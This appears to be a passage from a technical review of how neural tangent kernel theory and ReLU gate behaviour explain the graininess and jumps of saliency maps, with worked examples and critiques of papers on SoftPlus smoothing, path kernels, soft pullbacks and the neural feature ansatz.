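Balduzzi and colleagues found the same split in their own measurements of 100 random networks with 100 units per layer. With batch normalisation, a quarter of the units were on for both inputs, while without it the share rose with depth. Batch normalisation subtracts each unit's average over the batch, which removes the common part that makes activations more and more alike. Their $1/2^L$ therefore describes random networks with batch normalisation well, and the slower $1/L^3$ decay applies to those without it.

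Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the decay further. With batch normalisation, the correlation in these residual networks falls only like $1/\sqrt{L}$. If each layer's contribution is also scaled down to a tenth, the predicted correlation at 100 layers is still 0.7. Balduzzi and colleagues checked the pattern on convolutional networks with 256 images from CIFAR-10. Groups of images with similar gradients were visible at two layers in both kinds of network, but at 50 layers they remained visible only in the residual one. These results are for untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training.

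To study nearby inputs, they also plotted the gradient of random networks with a single input feature at 256 points on a line. With one hidden layer, the gradient looked like Brownian motion, the path of a particle that takes many small random steps, and they prove that it converges to Brownian motion as the width grows. The closed form shows the same roughness for unit inputs with many features. The mean squared difference between two saliency maps is $2(1-k_0)=2\theta/\pi$ times the mean squared length of one map, so it is proportional to the angle $\theta$ between the inputs. Similarly, the mean squared change in Brownian motion is proportional to the distance between the two points, not to the distance squared as for a smooth curve.

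Rotating the input by one degree changes the saliency map by about 11% of its length in a network with one hidden layer, and by about a third in a network with ten. Some of the graininess in saliency maps is therefore a property of random ReLU networks and unrelated to the data.

### What training adds to the map

In the kernel regime, the trained network is $f_0(x)+\sum_i\alpha_i\,\Theta(x,x^{(i)})$, where $f_0$ is the network at random initialization. Its saliency map is the gradient of this sum, so it includes the noise in $\nabla_x f_0$. For a 784-pixel input, that noise has norm about 28, while a single training example with a target of size 1 adds a term of norm about 1. More examples add more, but the sum of their terms is always a linear combination of the training inputs and $x$, so it can't cancel noise outside their span. Averaging the maps of many independently initialized networks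 would remove the noise, because $f_0$ is zero on average.

The rest of the map comes from differentiating the closed form. For one hidden layer and inputs of length 1, write $u_i$ and $s_i$ for the cosine and sine of the angle between $x$ and $x^{(i)}$. Training example $i$ then adds

$$\alpha_i\Bigl[\,k_0(u_i)\,x^{(i)}\;+\;\Bigl(k_0(u_i)\,x^{(i)}+\frac{s_i}{\pi}\,x\Bigr)\;+\;\frac{u_i}{\pi s_i}\bigl(x^{(i)}-u_i\,x\bigr)\Bigr]$$

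to the map. The first part comes from the change in the first-layer weights and is the PTK times the training input, as in the identities for finite networks. The part in round brackets comes from the change in the output weights, and the last one from gates that switch during training.

In a very wide network, gate switches can change a saliency map by a finite amount even though each weight hardly moves and the kernel stays fixed. Only about $\sqrt m$ of the $m$ gates switch, but the direction in which each one switches depends on the sign of its output weight, so the effects add up instead of cancelling. Experiments show a similar difference between individual and total changes. RBC Borealis trained networks of width 10, 50 and 1,000 and found that individual weights changed less as the width grew, while the size of the total change stayed roughly constant. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi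 (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found that the changes in single hidden activations vanish as width grows but their combined size does not.

Take a single training input, $z=(0.6,0.8)$, with a target of 1, and leave out the starting network. Since $\Theta(z,z)=2$, the coefficient is $\alpha=1/2$. The saliency map at $x=(1,0)$ is:

| Source | Feature $a$ | Feature $b$ |
|---|---|---|
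| First-layer weights | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Output weights | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Switched gates | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.66 |

As in the one-unit network trained on the same input, feature $b$ has the higher saliency although it is zero here. The output is 0.55.

### The kink at a training input

The last part of the formula divides by $s_i$, which goes to zero as $x$ approaches the training input. The vector $x^{(i)}-u_i x$ shrinks at the same rate, so the map stays finite, but its limit depends on the side from which $x$ approaches. For a small angle $\theta$, the kernel is

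$$\Theta\approx 2-\frac{\theta}{\pi}.$$

Training on an input $z$ raises the network's output through the units that are active at $z$. The increase falls linearly as $x$ turns away from $z$ in any direction, like the surface of a cone around its tip, because the number of these units that switch off grows in proportion to the angle between $x$ and $z$.

Along a path that passes through the training input, the kernel's slope changes from $+1/\pi$ to $-1/\pi$. The input gradient therefore jumps by $2/\pi$ times that example's coefficient.

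In the example, the saliency map just beside $z$ is $(0.47,0.90)$ on the side towards the $a$ axis and $(0.73,0.70)$ on the side towards the $b$ axis. The two inputs and their outputs are nearly identical, but the ranking of the features reverses.

A finite network generally has no kink exactly at $z$. Its gates switch one at a time as the input changes direction, so the gradient makes many small jumps close to $z$ instead of a single large one.

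Large coefficients cause large jumps in the gradient, and nearby training inputs with conflicting labels produce large coefficients. Suppose two inputs one degree apart have targets of 1 and −1. The predictor must fall by 2 within one degree, so the coefficients are about 180 and −180 and the slope between the inputs is about 115. Just outside the pair, the slopes of the two inputs' kernel terms cancel, and the predictor is almost flat along the same direction. Kernel ridge regression reduces the jumps by adding a constant to the kernel of each training input with itself. A constant of 0.1 reduces the coefficients to about 9.5 and the slope to about 6.

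### Integrated gradients across the kink

A jump in the gradient at a single point doesn't affect its integral along a line, so integrated gradients is still defined when its path crosses a kink. With the baseline $(1,0)$, the path to $z$ meets the kink only at its endpoint. The attributions are $(-0.20,0.65)$, which sum to 0.45, the difference between the outputs 1 and 0.55. They change continuously as the input moves past $z$.

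The zero baseline is an exception. Multiplying an input by a positive constant doesn't change any angle, so in a bias-free network the kink runs along the whole ray from the origin through $z$. The path from zero to $z$ lies on that ray. The attributions still sum to 1, but the gradient that should divide this total between the features doesn't exist anywhere on the path. Just beside the ray, integrated gradients equals gradient times input, so it also jumps, from $(0.28,0.72)$ on one side to $(0.44,0.56)$ on the other.

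Random first-layer biases remove this problem. They act as weights on an extra input fixed at 1, so scaling the original features now changes the input's angle to the training input. The kink therefore shrinks from a ray to a single point, the training input. Biases that start at zero don't help, because the gates at initialization still depend only on the input's direction.

### How rough the functions can be

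The kinks also limit what anyone can guarantee about saliency in the kernel regime. A kernel comes with a space of functions, which contains all weighted sums of kernels centred on data points and their limits. Each function has a norm, and kernel regression picks the function with the smallest norm that fits the labels. A function of norm 1 can't change by more than the distance between the kernel's feature vectors at the two inputs. For the one-hidden-layer NTK and a small angle, that distance is

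$$\sqrt{2\,\Theta(z,z)-2\,\Theta(x,z)}\approx\sqrt{2\theta/\pi}.$$

Because the bound scales with the square root of the angle, the average slope it allows grows without limit as the angle shrinks to zero. It allows 6 per radian over one degree and 60 per radian over a hundredth of a degree. Bietti and Mairal prove that the space contains functions of norm 1 with arbitrarily steep slopes, so a small norm doesn't guarantee a small input gradient.

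They trace this to the gradients with respect to the first-layer weights, which bring in $k_0$. If only the output layer trains, the kernel is $k_1$, which has no kink, and a function of norm 1 has a slope of at most 1. Thus $k_0$, the factor that gives the similarity of random saliency maps, also makes trained maps jump. In their experiment with convolutional kernels on digit images, small deformations moved an image's feature vector faster under the NTK than under the kernel for training only the last layer, as expected from the square root. The roughness depends on the sharp corner of the ReLU, and Mehrpanah and colleagues show that smoothing the activation gives a smoother kernel.

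*A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* (2021) disputes Bietti and Mairal's result, arguing that the kernel, as a function of one input, has bounded slope and is differentiable where the two inputs coincide. The expansion $2-\theta/\pi$ supports the bounded slope, but it also shows that the kernel has a cone-shaped peak where the inputs coincide, so it isn't differentiable there. The bounded slope doesn't contradict Bietti and Mairal, because their proposition is about the distance between feature vectors, which grows like $\sqrt\theta$, and not about the kernel's value.

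### The Laplace kernel and the effect of depth

The Laplace kernel, $e^{-c\|x-z\|}$, is much older than the NTK and has the same kind of tip. The constant $c$ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (Geifman et al., 2020) compares the two kernels on inputs of length 1 by splitting each into waves on the sphere and measuring the weight at each frequency $k$. For both the Laplace kernel and the NTK of a network with biases and one hidden layer, the weight falls like $k^{-d}$, so the two kernels have the same space of functions. The Gaussian kernel, which is smooth at its peak, gives high frequencies exponentially little weight.

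In experiments on real data, the Laplace kernel and the NTK performed almost identically. The Laplace kernel, which is simpler, is therefore a useful model of why saliency jumps at training inputs. Each example contributes a cone, and the slope of the cone changes sign at its tip. The Laplace kernel is less reliable for computing the saliency maps themselves, because differentiation magnifies rapid variations, so two predictors can agree closely in their outputs and still differ in their gradients. The kernels also differ away from the sphere, where the Laplace kernel has a kink at one point and the bias-free NTK has one along a ray. *An Empirical Analysis of the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2022) develops a method for matching the two kernels' predictions, but this doesn't guarantee that their saliency maps will match.

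Bietti and Bach explain why adding layers doesn't change the function space. They prove that the weight on high frequencies depends on how the kernel behaves where two inputs point in the same or opposite directions. With $u=1-t$, the ReLU NTK has a $\sqrt t$ term at every depth, which is the kink in another notation. The weights therefore fall at the same rate as frequency increases for deep and shallow networks.

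Depth does change the size of the kink. Near a training input, the kernel with $L$ hidden layers is approximately

$$\Theta\approx(L+1)-\frac{L(L+1)}{2\pi}\,\theta,$$

because the term of layer $l$ passes through $L-l$ layers of gates and each of them contributes a slope of $1/\pi$. The jump in the input gradient is $L(L+1)/\pi$ times the coefficient. For a single training example with a target of 1, the coefficient is $1/(L+1)$ and the jump is $L/\pi$, which is 0.32 with one hidden layer, 0.95 with three and 3.2 with ten. Geifman and colleagues likewise report that deeper NTKs are more sharply peaked and correspond to a larger $c$. Deep and shallow networks in the kernel regime can therefore represent the same functions and still produce very different saliency maps from the same data.

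At extreme depth, the cones become narrow spikes. The kernel is then close to a quarter of its maximum for almost every pair of distinct directions, so the predictor is nearly the same for all new inputs of a given length. St-Arnaud and colleagues review earlier proofs that this limit no longer depends on the data. They show that the predictor remains useful if depth and training time grow at suitable rates with dataset size.

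## Experiments that smooth the activations or change the backward pass

The saliency maps of ReLU networks tend to look grainy, with large differences between neighbouring pixels. The ReLU's corner puts a kink in the infinite-width kernel, so smoother activation functions might produce smoother maps. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained networks with such functions to test this. Other researchers leave the trained network unchanged and smooth only the gates used in the backward pass.

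### What smoothing does to the kernel

Mehrpanah and colleagues replace the ReLU with SoftPlus,

$$\mathrm{SoftPlus}_\beta(h)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\bigl(1+e^{\beta h}\bigr),$$

which approaches the ReLU as $\beta$ grows. In their theory, SoftPlus stands for a ReLU convolved with a Gaussian of precision $\beta$. This means averaging the ReLU's output over random noise of variance $1/\beta$ in its pre-activation.

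For the Gaussian version, we can work out the effect on the kernel exactly. Take the random one-hidden-layer network of the previous section and two inputs of length 1 with cosine $u$. A hidden unit's pre-activations at the two inputs have variance 1 and correlation $u$. Independent noise at each input lowers the correlation to $u/(1+1/\beta)$, so the PTK changes from $k_0(u)$ to

$$k_0\!\left(\frac{\beta u}{1+\beta}\right).$$

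The kink at identical inputs arises because $k_0$ is infinitely steep at 1. With $\beta=1$, the argument of $k_0$ is $u/2$, which never reaches 1, so the kink disappears. Rotating an input with many features by one degree then changes the saliency map by 0.9% of its length, compared with about 11% with ReLUs.

That calculation compares the maps of two nearby inputs, whereas graininess is variation between neighbouring pixels of a single map. Smoothing the activation function doesn't reduce graininess in this random network, because the weights leaving different pixels are independent and each map is almost pure noise across the image with either activation function. A theory of grainy maps therefore has to connect smoothness between inputs with smoothness between pixels. Mehrpanah and colleagues claim that the two are connected for images, and that if a network's function has more high-frequency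 content, so do its saliency maps.

### Expected frequency

Their measure of graininess is the expected frequency. They first replace each entry of the input gradient with its rank within the map, so that only the ordering matters. A Fourier transform then writes the map as a sum of waves across the image. If $S(\omega)$ is the share of the map's power at spatial frequency $\omega$, averaged over all directions, the expected frequency is the mean

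$$\mathrm{EF}=\int \omega\,S(\omega)\,d\omega .$$

Expected frequency is low for a map made of broad patches and high for one that alternates from pixel to pixel. Mehrpanah and colleagues average over 1,000 images.

They trained plain convolutional networks with three to five layers on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), CIFAR-10, and two image sizes of Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using ten random seeds for each. Expected frequency rose on average with $\beta$ on all four datasets, as predicted. For the Imagenette network, replacing ReLUs with SoftPlus at $\beta=0.9$ reduced it by almost half, from .390 to .202.

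ReLU networks usually learn faster, so Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped each network once its validation accuracy reached a cap of 80% on Fashion-MNIST, 70% on CIFAR-10 or 60% on Imagenette. The networks are therefore equally accurate but have trained for different amounts of time. A smoothed network that needs more steps to reach the cap may move its first-layer weights further from their random starting values, which add noise to the map. Longer training could therefore explain part of the difference.

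Mehrpanah and colleagues also trained Imagenette networks for about 200 epochs without a cap. Larger values of $\beta$ still gave maps with more high-frequency content, but the trend was less clear. The smoother networks also ended with lower validation accuracy. The researchers give no figures for this difference, but show it in a plot where training and test accuracy share a scale from 70% to 90%.

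Varying the depth from four to seven layers made little difference to how quickly power fell as frequency increased. The paper relates this to Bietti and Bach's result that deep and shallow ReLU kernels have the same function space. Batch normalisation made the maps much grainier, and skip connections made them slightly grainier. Balduzzi and colleagues found that skip connections made gradients less noisy, but both findings can be true because they compared gradients at different inputs, while expected frequency compares pixels within one map.

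### SmoothGrad and the explanation gap

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues proposed in 2017, makes an attribution map less grainy without retraining the network. It adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients. The average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network, $\tilde f(x)=\mathbb{E}[f(x+\varepsilon)]$, where $\varepsilon$ is the noise.

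Mehrpanah and colleagues call such a function a surrogate and define the explanation gap as its distance from the original network, measured through the gradients over the data $\mathcal X$:

$$\mathcal{G}(f,\tilde f)=\int_{\mathcal X}\bigl\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla\tilde f(x)\bigr\|^2dx .$$

They consider most surrogates inaccessible, so they use the absolute change in expected frequency as a proxy. The table gives their results for the Imagenette network.

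| Method | ReLU: expected frequency | Gap | SoftPlus: expected frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | .390 | .000 | .202 | .000 |
| SmoothGrad | .286 | .104 | .196 | .005 |
| Integrated gradients | .396 | .007 | .205 | .003 |
| DeepLIFT | .394 | .005 | .204 | .002 |
| Guided Backpropagation | .300 | .090 | .202 | .000 |
| Grad-CAM | .293 | .097 | .177 | .025 |

Guided Backpropagation removes negative signals at each ReLU during the backward pass, and Grad-CAM builds a coarse map from a late convolutional layer. Both methods and SmoothGrad make the ReLU network's maps smoother, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT leave them as grainy as before.

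The proxy can't show whether a smoother map is less faithful, because any reduction in expected frequency counts as a gap of that size. Two maps can also disagree when the gap is small. Moving a bright spot from a dog to the grass beside it leaves the power spectrum unchanged, so the gap would be zero. Mehrpanah and colleagues list this insensitivity to shifts as an advantage, but location is most of what an explanation of an image conveys. SmoothGrad doesn't need the proxy, because its map is the gradient of the surrogate, and subtracting that map from the input gradient gives the gap as originally defined.

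The SoftPlus network's own gradient has a gap of zero because it is compared with itself. It explains the SoftPlus network faithfully, but that is a different and possibly less accurate network, so the gradient doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing ReLU classifier.

Smoothing the explanation also has less effect in a standard pretrained ResNet-50, where SmoothGrad lowers the expected frequency only from .263 to .247. Grad-CAM has the largest gap in this network, at .130.

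### Testing the proof

Mehrpanah and colleagues' proof takes four shortcuts, and two of them undermine its conclusion.

The harmless errors are algebraic. The proof that a smoother activation gives a smoother kernel adds the variance of the smoothing noise to that of the pre-activations, but writes the noise variance as $\beta$ instead of $1/\beta$. As printed, the argument implies that a larger $\beta$ gives a smoother kernel, which is the opposite of the claim and of the experiments. With $1/\beta$, it leads to the formula $k_0(\beta u/(1+\beta))$ above and supports the claim.

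The other algebraic slip is in a bound on the trained network's power at each frequency. The trained network is a weighted sum of kernels centred on the training inputs, and the proof replaces the square of this sum with a sum of squares, dropping the cross terms. This is invalid in general, since $(1+1)^2=4$ but $1^2+1^2=2$. Multiplying the bound by the number of training examples repairs it. This factor is the same at every frequency, so it doesn't change how fast the bound falls.

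The more serious problems are in the step from the kernel to a single saliency map. The proof replaces the NTK with a Laplace kernel and reduces the training set to one image. The Laplace kernel is a reasonable substitute for studying how fast the weight on high frequencies falls, but the proof applies it to each pixel separately, as if the kernel compared the brightness of two images at one position at a time. The derivative of this kernel changes sign abruptly wherever the training image becomes brighter than the image being explained, and these jumps produce the high spatial frequencies.

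The Laplace kernel that resembles the NTK, $e^{-c\|x-z\|}$, depends on the distance between whole images, so its gradient with respect to $x$ is a multiple of $x-z$. The same is true of the much smoother Gaussian kernel.

Suppose the training image is a strip of four pixels, $(1,2,3,4)$, and we want to explain the strip $(4,3,2,1)$. The difference is $(3,1,-1,-3)$. Both kernels give a saliency map proportional to this difference, so both maps have the same expected frequency. With $c=1$, the proof's pixel-by-pixel Laplace kernel instead gives a map proportional to $(0.14,1,-1,-0.14)$, which changes sign abruptly in the middle, where the strips cross.

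With a single training image, the sharpness of a distance-based kernel doesn't affect how grainy the map is. The NTK of a fully connected network behaves similarly, because its gradient is a blend of the training image and the explained image, and the activation function affects only the proportions.

If the kernel explains the experiments, the effect must come from the way many training images combine, or from convolutions. A convolutional kernel compares patches, so its derivative can change abruptly from one place in the image to another. Mehrpanah and colleagues chose the general NTK over the convolutional one, although all the networks in their main experiments are convolutional. They also acknowledge assuming, without proof, that the learned features vary smoothly across the image. Their experiments are good evidence that smoothing the activation makes the maps of small convolutional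 networks less grainy, but don't establish that the kernel is the reason.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer splits an image into patches and uses attention layers to exchange information between them. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained two from scratch on Imagenette, one with ReLU and one with GELU, a smooth activation function common in transformers. The expected frequency was .239 with ReLU and .248 with GELU, so the smoother activation gave slightly grainier maps.

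They suggest that transformers may have a different kind of kernel from the one their theory assumes. The difference is only 4%, and they report a single value for each version without the variation between training runs, so I would not read much into its direction. But it shows that the large effect in convolutional networks doesn't carry over to this architecture. The ReLU transformer's maps were already much less grainy than the ReLU convolutional network's, which suggests that architecture can matter more than the activation function.

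### A network as a sum over paths

Kernels can also describe a ReLU network through its gates. Chandrashekar Lakshminarayanan and Amit Vikram Singh, who wrote *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, split a network into paths. A path starts at an input feature, passes through one unit in each hidden layer and ends at the output. Its value $v_p$ is the product of the weights along it, and it is active if all its gates are on. In a bias-free network, the output is the sum over all paths

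$$f(x)=\sum_p x_{j(p)}\,A_p(x)\,v_p ,$$

where $j(p)$ is the feature at which path $p$ starts and $A_p(x)$ is 1 if the path is active and 0 otherwise. Within a linear region the activities are constant, so the input gradient is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,j(p)=j}A_p(x)\,v_p .$$

The saliency of a feature is the total value of the active paths that start there.

The three-unit network $\max(a,0)-\max(b,0)+2\max(a-b,0)$ has six paths:

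| Path | Value | Active at (2, 1) | Active at (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, first unit | 1 | yes | yes |
| $a$, second unit | 0 | yes | yes |
| $a$, third unit | 2 | yes | no |
| $b$, first unit | 0 | yes | yes |
| $b$, second unit | −1 | yes | yes |
| $b$, third unit | −2 | yes | no |

Adding up the values of the active paths gives the familiar saliency maps, $(3,-3)$ at $(2,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ at $(1,2)$.

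The neural path kernel compares two inputs through their active paths alone:

$$H(x,z)=(x\cdot z)\,\Lambda(x,z).$$

Here $\Lambda(x,z)$ is the number of paths that start at a given input feature and are active at both $x$ and $z$. This number is the same for every feature because every feature feeds every unit in the first hidden layer. For the two inputs in the table, $\Lambda=2$ and $H=4\times2=8$.

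The first-layer term of the NTK is also 8 for this pair, but only because the two shared units have output weights of size 1. For $(2,1)$ with itself, $H$ is $5\times3=15$ and the first-layer term is 30. The path kernel counts each active unit once, while the first-layer term weights each by its squared output weight, which is 4 for the third unit. Changing the output weights doesn't switch any hidden gate, so it can alter every saliency map without affecting $H$. The path kernel therefore determines even less about saliency than the NTK does.

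There is still a connection on average. Suppose the weights are independent random numbers of size $\sigma$ with random signs, and the gates don't depend on them. In the inner product of two saliency maps, the products of different paths average to zero, because each contains at least one weight that appears only once. A path that is active at both inputs contributes its squared value. With $d$ input features and $L+1$ weights on each path, the expected inner product is

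$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_x f(x)\cdot\nabla_x f(z)\bigr]=d\,\sigma^{2(L+1)}\,\Lambda(x,z).$$

When the path values are random, the number of shared active paths therefore equals the expected similarity of the saliency maps, up to a constant. Training changes the path values, so this relation may not hold after training.

Explanations can also use only some of the paths through the network. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) explains a prediction with a piecewise linear model of a subset of the hidden units. Different subsets give different explanations of the same input, so the paper also presents an algorithm for choosing a subset that explains the output consistently.

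### Fixed gates and learned gates

Lakshminarayanan and Singh separate the gates from the path values by using two networks of the same shape. A feature network determines which gates are on for each input. A value network passes the input through those gates using its own weights. They prove that if the gates are fixed and independent of the value network's random initial weights, the value network's NTK at infinite width is a constant multiple of the neural path kernel.

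This limit differs from that of an ordinary ReLU network, whose gates depend on the same weights that carry the signal. For one hidden layer and unit-length inputs 60 degrees apart, making the gates independent of those weights lowers the last-layer term from 0.61 to 0.33 and the whole kernel from 0.94 to 0.67.

The experiments compared several ways of setting the gates. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over five runs, for a fully connected network on handwritten digits (MNIST) and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

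| Gates | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random and fixed | 96.0% | 67.1% |
| Learned in the separate feature network | 98.2% | 77.1% |
| Copied from a trained ReLU network and fixed | 97.8% | 79.7% |
| Ordinary ReLU network | 98.1% | 80.3% |

On CIFAR-10, learned gates gave about 13 percentage points higher accuracy than random ones. A value network that started from random weights almost matched the ordinary network's accuracy when it used that network's trained gates. Gates copied after 10 epochs of training gave 72%, and gates copied later gave steadily higher accuracy. The exact infinite-width convolutional kernel, which has no learned gates, reached 77.4%. Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that finite networks outperform this kernel because they learn their gates.

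They also conclude that the gates store almost all the useful information in a trained network. This goes a little too far, because the value network still had to learn its weights from the labelled training data. The weights are also essential for saliency. A network with copied gates has the same active paths at every input as the network that supplied them, but their path values can differ, and so can their saliency maps. The experiments compared only accuracy.

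### Softening only the backward pass

If the active paths for each input were fixed in advance, a ReLU network's output would be linear in the path values, and the network would be a kernel machine over paths. But the gates depend on the weights, so training changes which paths are active. *Sample Compression, Support Vectors, and Generalization in Deep Learning* (2018) therefore calls the network "almost" a kernel classifier. It observes that sufficiently small changes to the weights switch no gates on the training inputs, so the path features of those inputs are locally constant. The same changes may still switch gates on new inputs.

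Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, began from a much stronger assumption. They hypothesised that during training a ReLU network comes to approximate a particular kernel machine over paths, and that hard gates obscure it in the gradient. Their method, which they first called excitation pullbacks, leaves the network's predictions unchanged but softens the gates when computing the explanation. In the notation used here, with $\odot$ for elementwise multiplication, the softened signal is

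$$\tilde\delta_l=\Phi\!\left(\frac{h_l}{\tau}\right)\odot\bigl(W_{l+1}^\top\tilde\delta_{l+1}\bigr),$$

where $\Phi$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and the temperature $\tau$ sets the width of the transition. A unit that is only just off still passes on part of its signal.

In the three-unit network at $(1,2)$, the pre-activations are 1, 2 and −1. With $\tau=1$ and $\Phi$ as the normal distribution function, the soft gates are 0.84, 0.98 and 0.16. They change the map from the ordinary gradient, $(1,-1)$, to $(1.16,-1.29)$. Multiplying the softened map by the input gives scores that sum to −1.43, but the network's output is −1. In bias-free ReLU networks, gradient times input is complete, meaning that its scores sum to the output. The softened map lacks this property because it is not the network's gradient.

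Consider a network with one hidden layer, and let $w$ be a unit's weight vector. SmoothGrad with input noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ equals a soft pullback with $\tau=\sigma\|w\|$ for each unit, because the noise gives the unit's pre-activation a standard deviation of $\sigma\|w\|$. In the example, noise with $\sigma=1$ gives $(1.32,-1.46)$. The soft pullback needs only one backward pass. In deeper networks the two methods differ, because noise at the input switches gates in different layers together.

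This difference also weakens the link to the kernel hypothesis. Satkiewicz argues that gradients are noisy because a path's activity is a product of separate gates, one per layer, while the network supposedly learns richer path features. But with soft gates, a path's activity is still a product of separate factors, so the modified backward pass can at best approximate those features.

The first version of the paper relied on images from three ImageNet classifiers, which showed sharp, recognisable features of the target class. A 2026 revision renames the method "semantic pullbacks" and tests it on 1,000 ImageNet validation images with ResNet-50, VGG and a transformer. The revision treats the network as a matrix that depends on the input and uses the transpose of that matrix to map an output direction back to the input. This replaces the kernel hypothesis as the main argument for the method.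 In a ReLU network, the transpose gives the ordinary gradient, so the method differs from the gradient only because of the softening.

For ResNet-50, Satkiewicz and colleagues report these averages:

| Metric | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Soft pullback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 83.3 | 66.9 | 66.8 | 6.0 |
| Focus (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
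| Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.12 |

Infidelity measures the difference between the change in output that the map predicts for a perturbed input and the actual change. Focus measures how much of the attribution falls on image regions that show the target class. Faithfulness correlation measures whether altering the patches with high scores changes the output more. Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the map when the input changes slightly.

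Replacing the gradient with a pullback, across three networks and several ways of using the gradient, gave better results in 46 of 60 comparisons, worse results in seven and inconclusive results in seven. The transformer's results were more mixed, with five of its 20 comparisons getting worse. Infidelity and Focus improved in every comparison, and Focus is the more informative of the two because it tests location directly. Infidelity depends on the size of the attribution scores as well as their pattern, so the infidelity of an all-zero map would have been a useful reference, but the results don't include it.

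The improvement in maximum sensitivity is weak evidence of a better explanation. As the temperature $\tau$ grows, every soft gate approaches one half, and the map becomes the same for all inputs. In the three-unit network it would be $(1.5,-1.5)$ everywhere. Such a map has a perfect sensitivity score but contains no information about the input. Satkiewicz and colleagues use a temperature of 0.6 for ReLUs, which is well short of this extreme, but softening the gates moves the map toward it.

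Wróbel and colleagues introduced DAVE, a method for vision transformers, in 2026. Satkiewicz and colleagues describe it as a refinement of pullbacks that averages over perturbed and spatially transformed copies of the input.

### Sanity checks

Adebayo and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that a saliency map can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the maps changed. The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided Backpropagation, which modifies the backward pass, produced similar maps even with the later layers randomised. Sixt and colleagues later found that the maps of several other methods that modify the backward pass didn't depend on the later layers' weights.

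When Satkiewicz presented excitation pullbacks online, a reader raised this objection and asked whether the method still held up. Satkiewicz replied that the theory was developed to argue that the method is faithful. According to the theory, if the network approximates a kernel machine over paths, pullbacks reveal that machine's decision boundary. Satkiewicz also pointed out that the images came from only five steps of simple gradient ascent, with no regularisation to make them look natural.

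The reply doesn't settle the matter, because it relies on the hypothesis in question. Using few steps and no regularisation rules out one source of attractive images, but the first-layer weights remain a possible source. Every pullback ends with a multiplication by $W_0^\top$. At a stationary point with weight decay, this turns any vector into a weighted sum of training inputs, or of patches of those inputs in a convolutional network. Natural-looking structure in a map can therefore come from the first layer even if the backward rule used in the layers above is wrong.

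Weight randomisation would test this with little compute, but it isn't among the six metrics in the revised paper. Soft pullbacks might well pass, because they keep negative signals, unlike Guided Backpropagation, and because they depend on the weights of every layer even at very high temperatures, where the map is the same for every input. That last case also shows why passing wouldn't be enough, since a map can depend on the weights without depending on the input.

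The revised paper tests whether the map changes with the class to be explained by measuring the similarity between maps for different classes. A value near zero means that the maps are largely unrelated. On ResNet-50, five steps of ascent gave a similarity of 0.21 with pullbacks and 0.002 with ordinary gradients. Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that different classes share visual features, which is plausible. They also observe that the ascent can gradually turn existing structures into features of the chosen class even when that class is absent from the image. An image produced this way may show what the network associates with a class, but it isn't evidence that those features caused the original prediction.

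## Measurements on trained networks

The identities so far hold for any weights, or for any weights at a stationary point, so they don't specify what the weights look like after a network has learned a task. Experiments have commonly found that the first-layer weights come to resemble the network's saliency averaged over the data. Other experiments replace a trained network with kernel regression on its own NTK and check how closely the two agree.

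### The neural feature ansatz

The diagonal entries of $W_0^\top W_0$ are the squared lengths of the columns $w_j$, where $w_j$ holds the weights leaving input feature $j$. The off-diagonal entries are the inner products between columns. Radhakrishnan and colleagues observed that training makes this matrix roughly proportional to the average gradient outer product (AGOP), or to a power of it. They called this relationship the neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is a working assumption). The ansatz also applies to every later layer, with that layer's weights and the gradient with respect to that layer's input.

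Beaglehole and colleagues measure the match with a correlation between matrices,

$$\rho(A,B)=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(A^\top B)}{\|A\|\,\|B\|},$$

which treats each matrix as a long list of numbers and takes the cosine. Neither matrix has negative eigenvalues, so the result lies between 0 and 1, and even unrelated matrices can score well above 0. In the three-unit network $\max(a,0)-\max(b,0)+2\max(a-b,0)$, which has had no training at all,

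$$W_0^\top W_0=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

and its correlation with the AGOP for the inputs $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ is 0.95. The identity matrix, which contains no information about the network, scores 0.71. A correlation therefore means little without a baseline.

Beaglehole and colleagues provide one. The AGOP equals $W_0^\top K W_0$, where $K$ is the average outer product of the backpropagated signals, so the ansatz would hold trivially if $K$ were a multiple of the identity. They trained a fully connected network on inputs with many independent features, only five of which affect the target:

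$$y=x_1x_2+x_2x_3+x_3x_4+x_4x_5+x_5x_1 .$$

After training, $K$ was far from the identity, since the standard deviation of its eigenvalues was 5.9 times their mean. The correlation between $W_0^\top W_0$ and the AGOP was still 0.93. When the researchers kept the eigenvalues of $K$ but gave it random eigenvectors, the correlation fell to 0.53. Training had evidently aligned the weights with the directions in which the signals vary most. The comparison gave the same result on CelebA, a dataset of faces.

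A possible reason is that, by the gradient formula, each update of $W_0$ is a sum of products $\delta_0 x^\top$. Its columns are therefore combinations of backpropagated signals, and $K$ is built from the same signals. To isolate this effect, Beaglehole and colleagues subtracted the initial weights from $W_0$ in both matrices. They proved that the two resulting matrices start to grow in the same way if the data is spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and the activation and target satisfy some assumptions.

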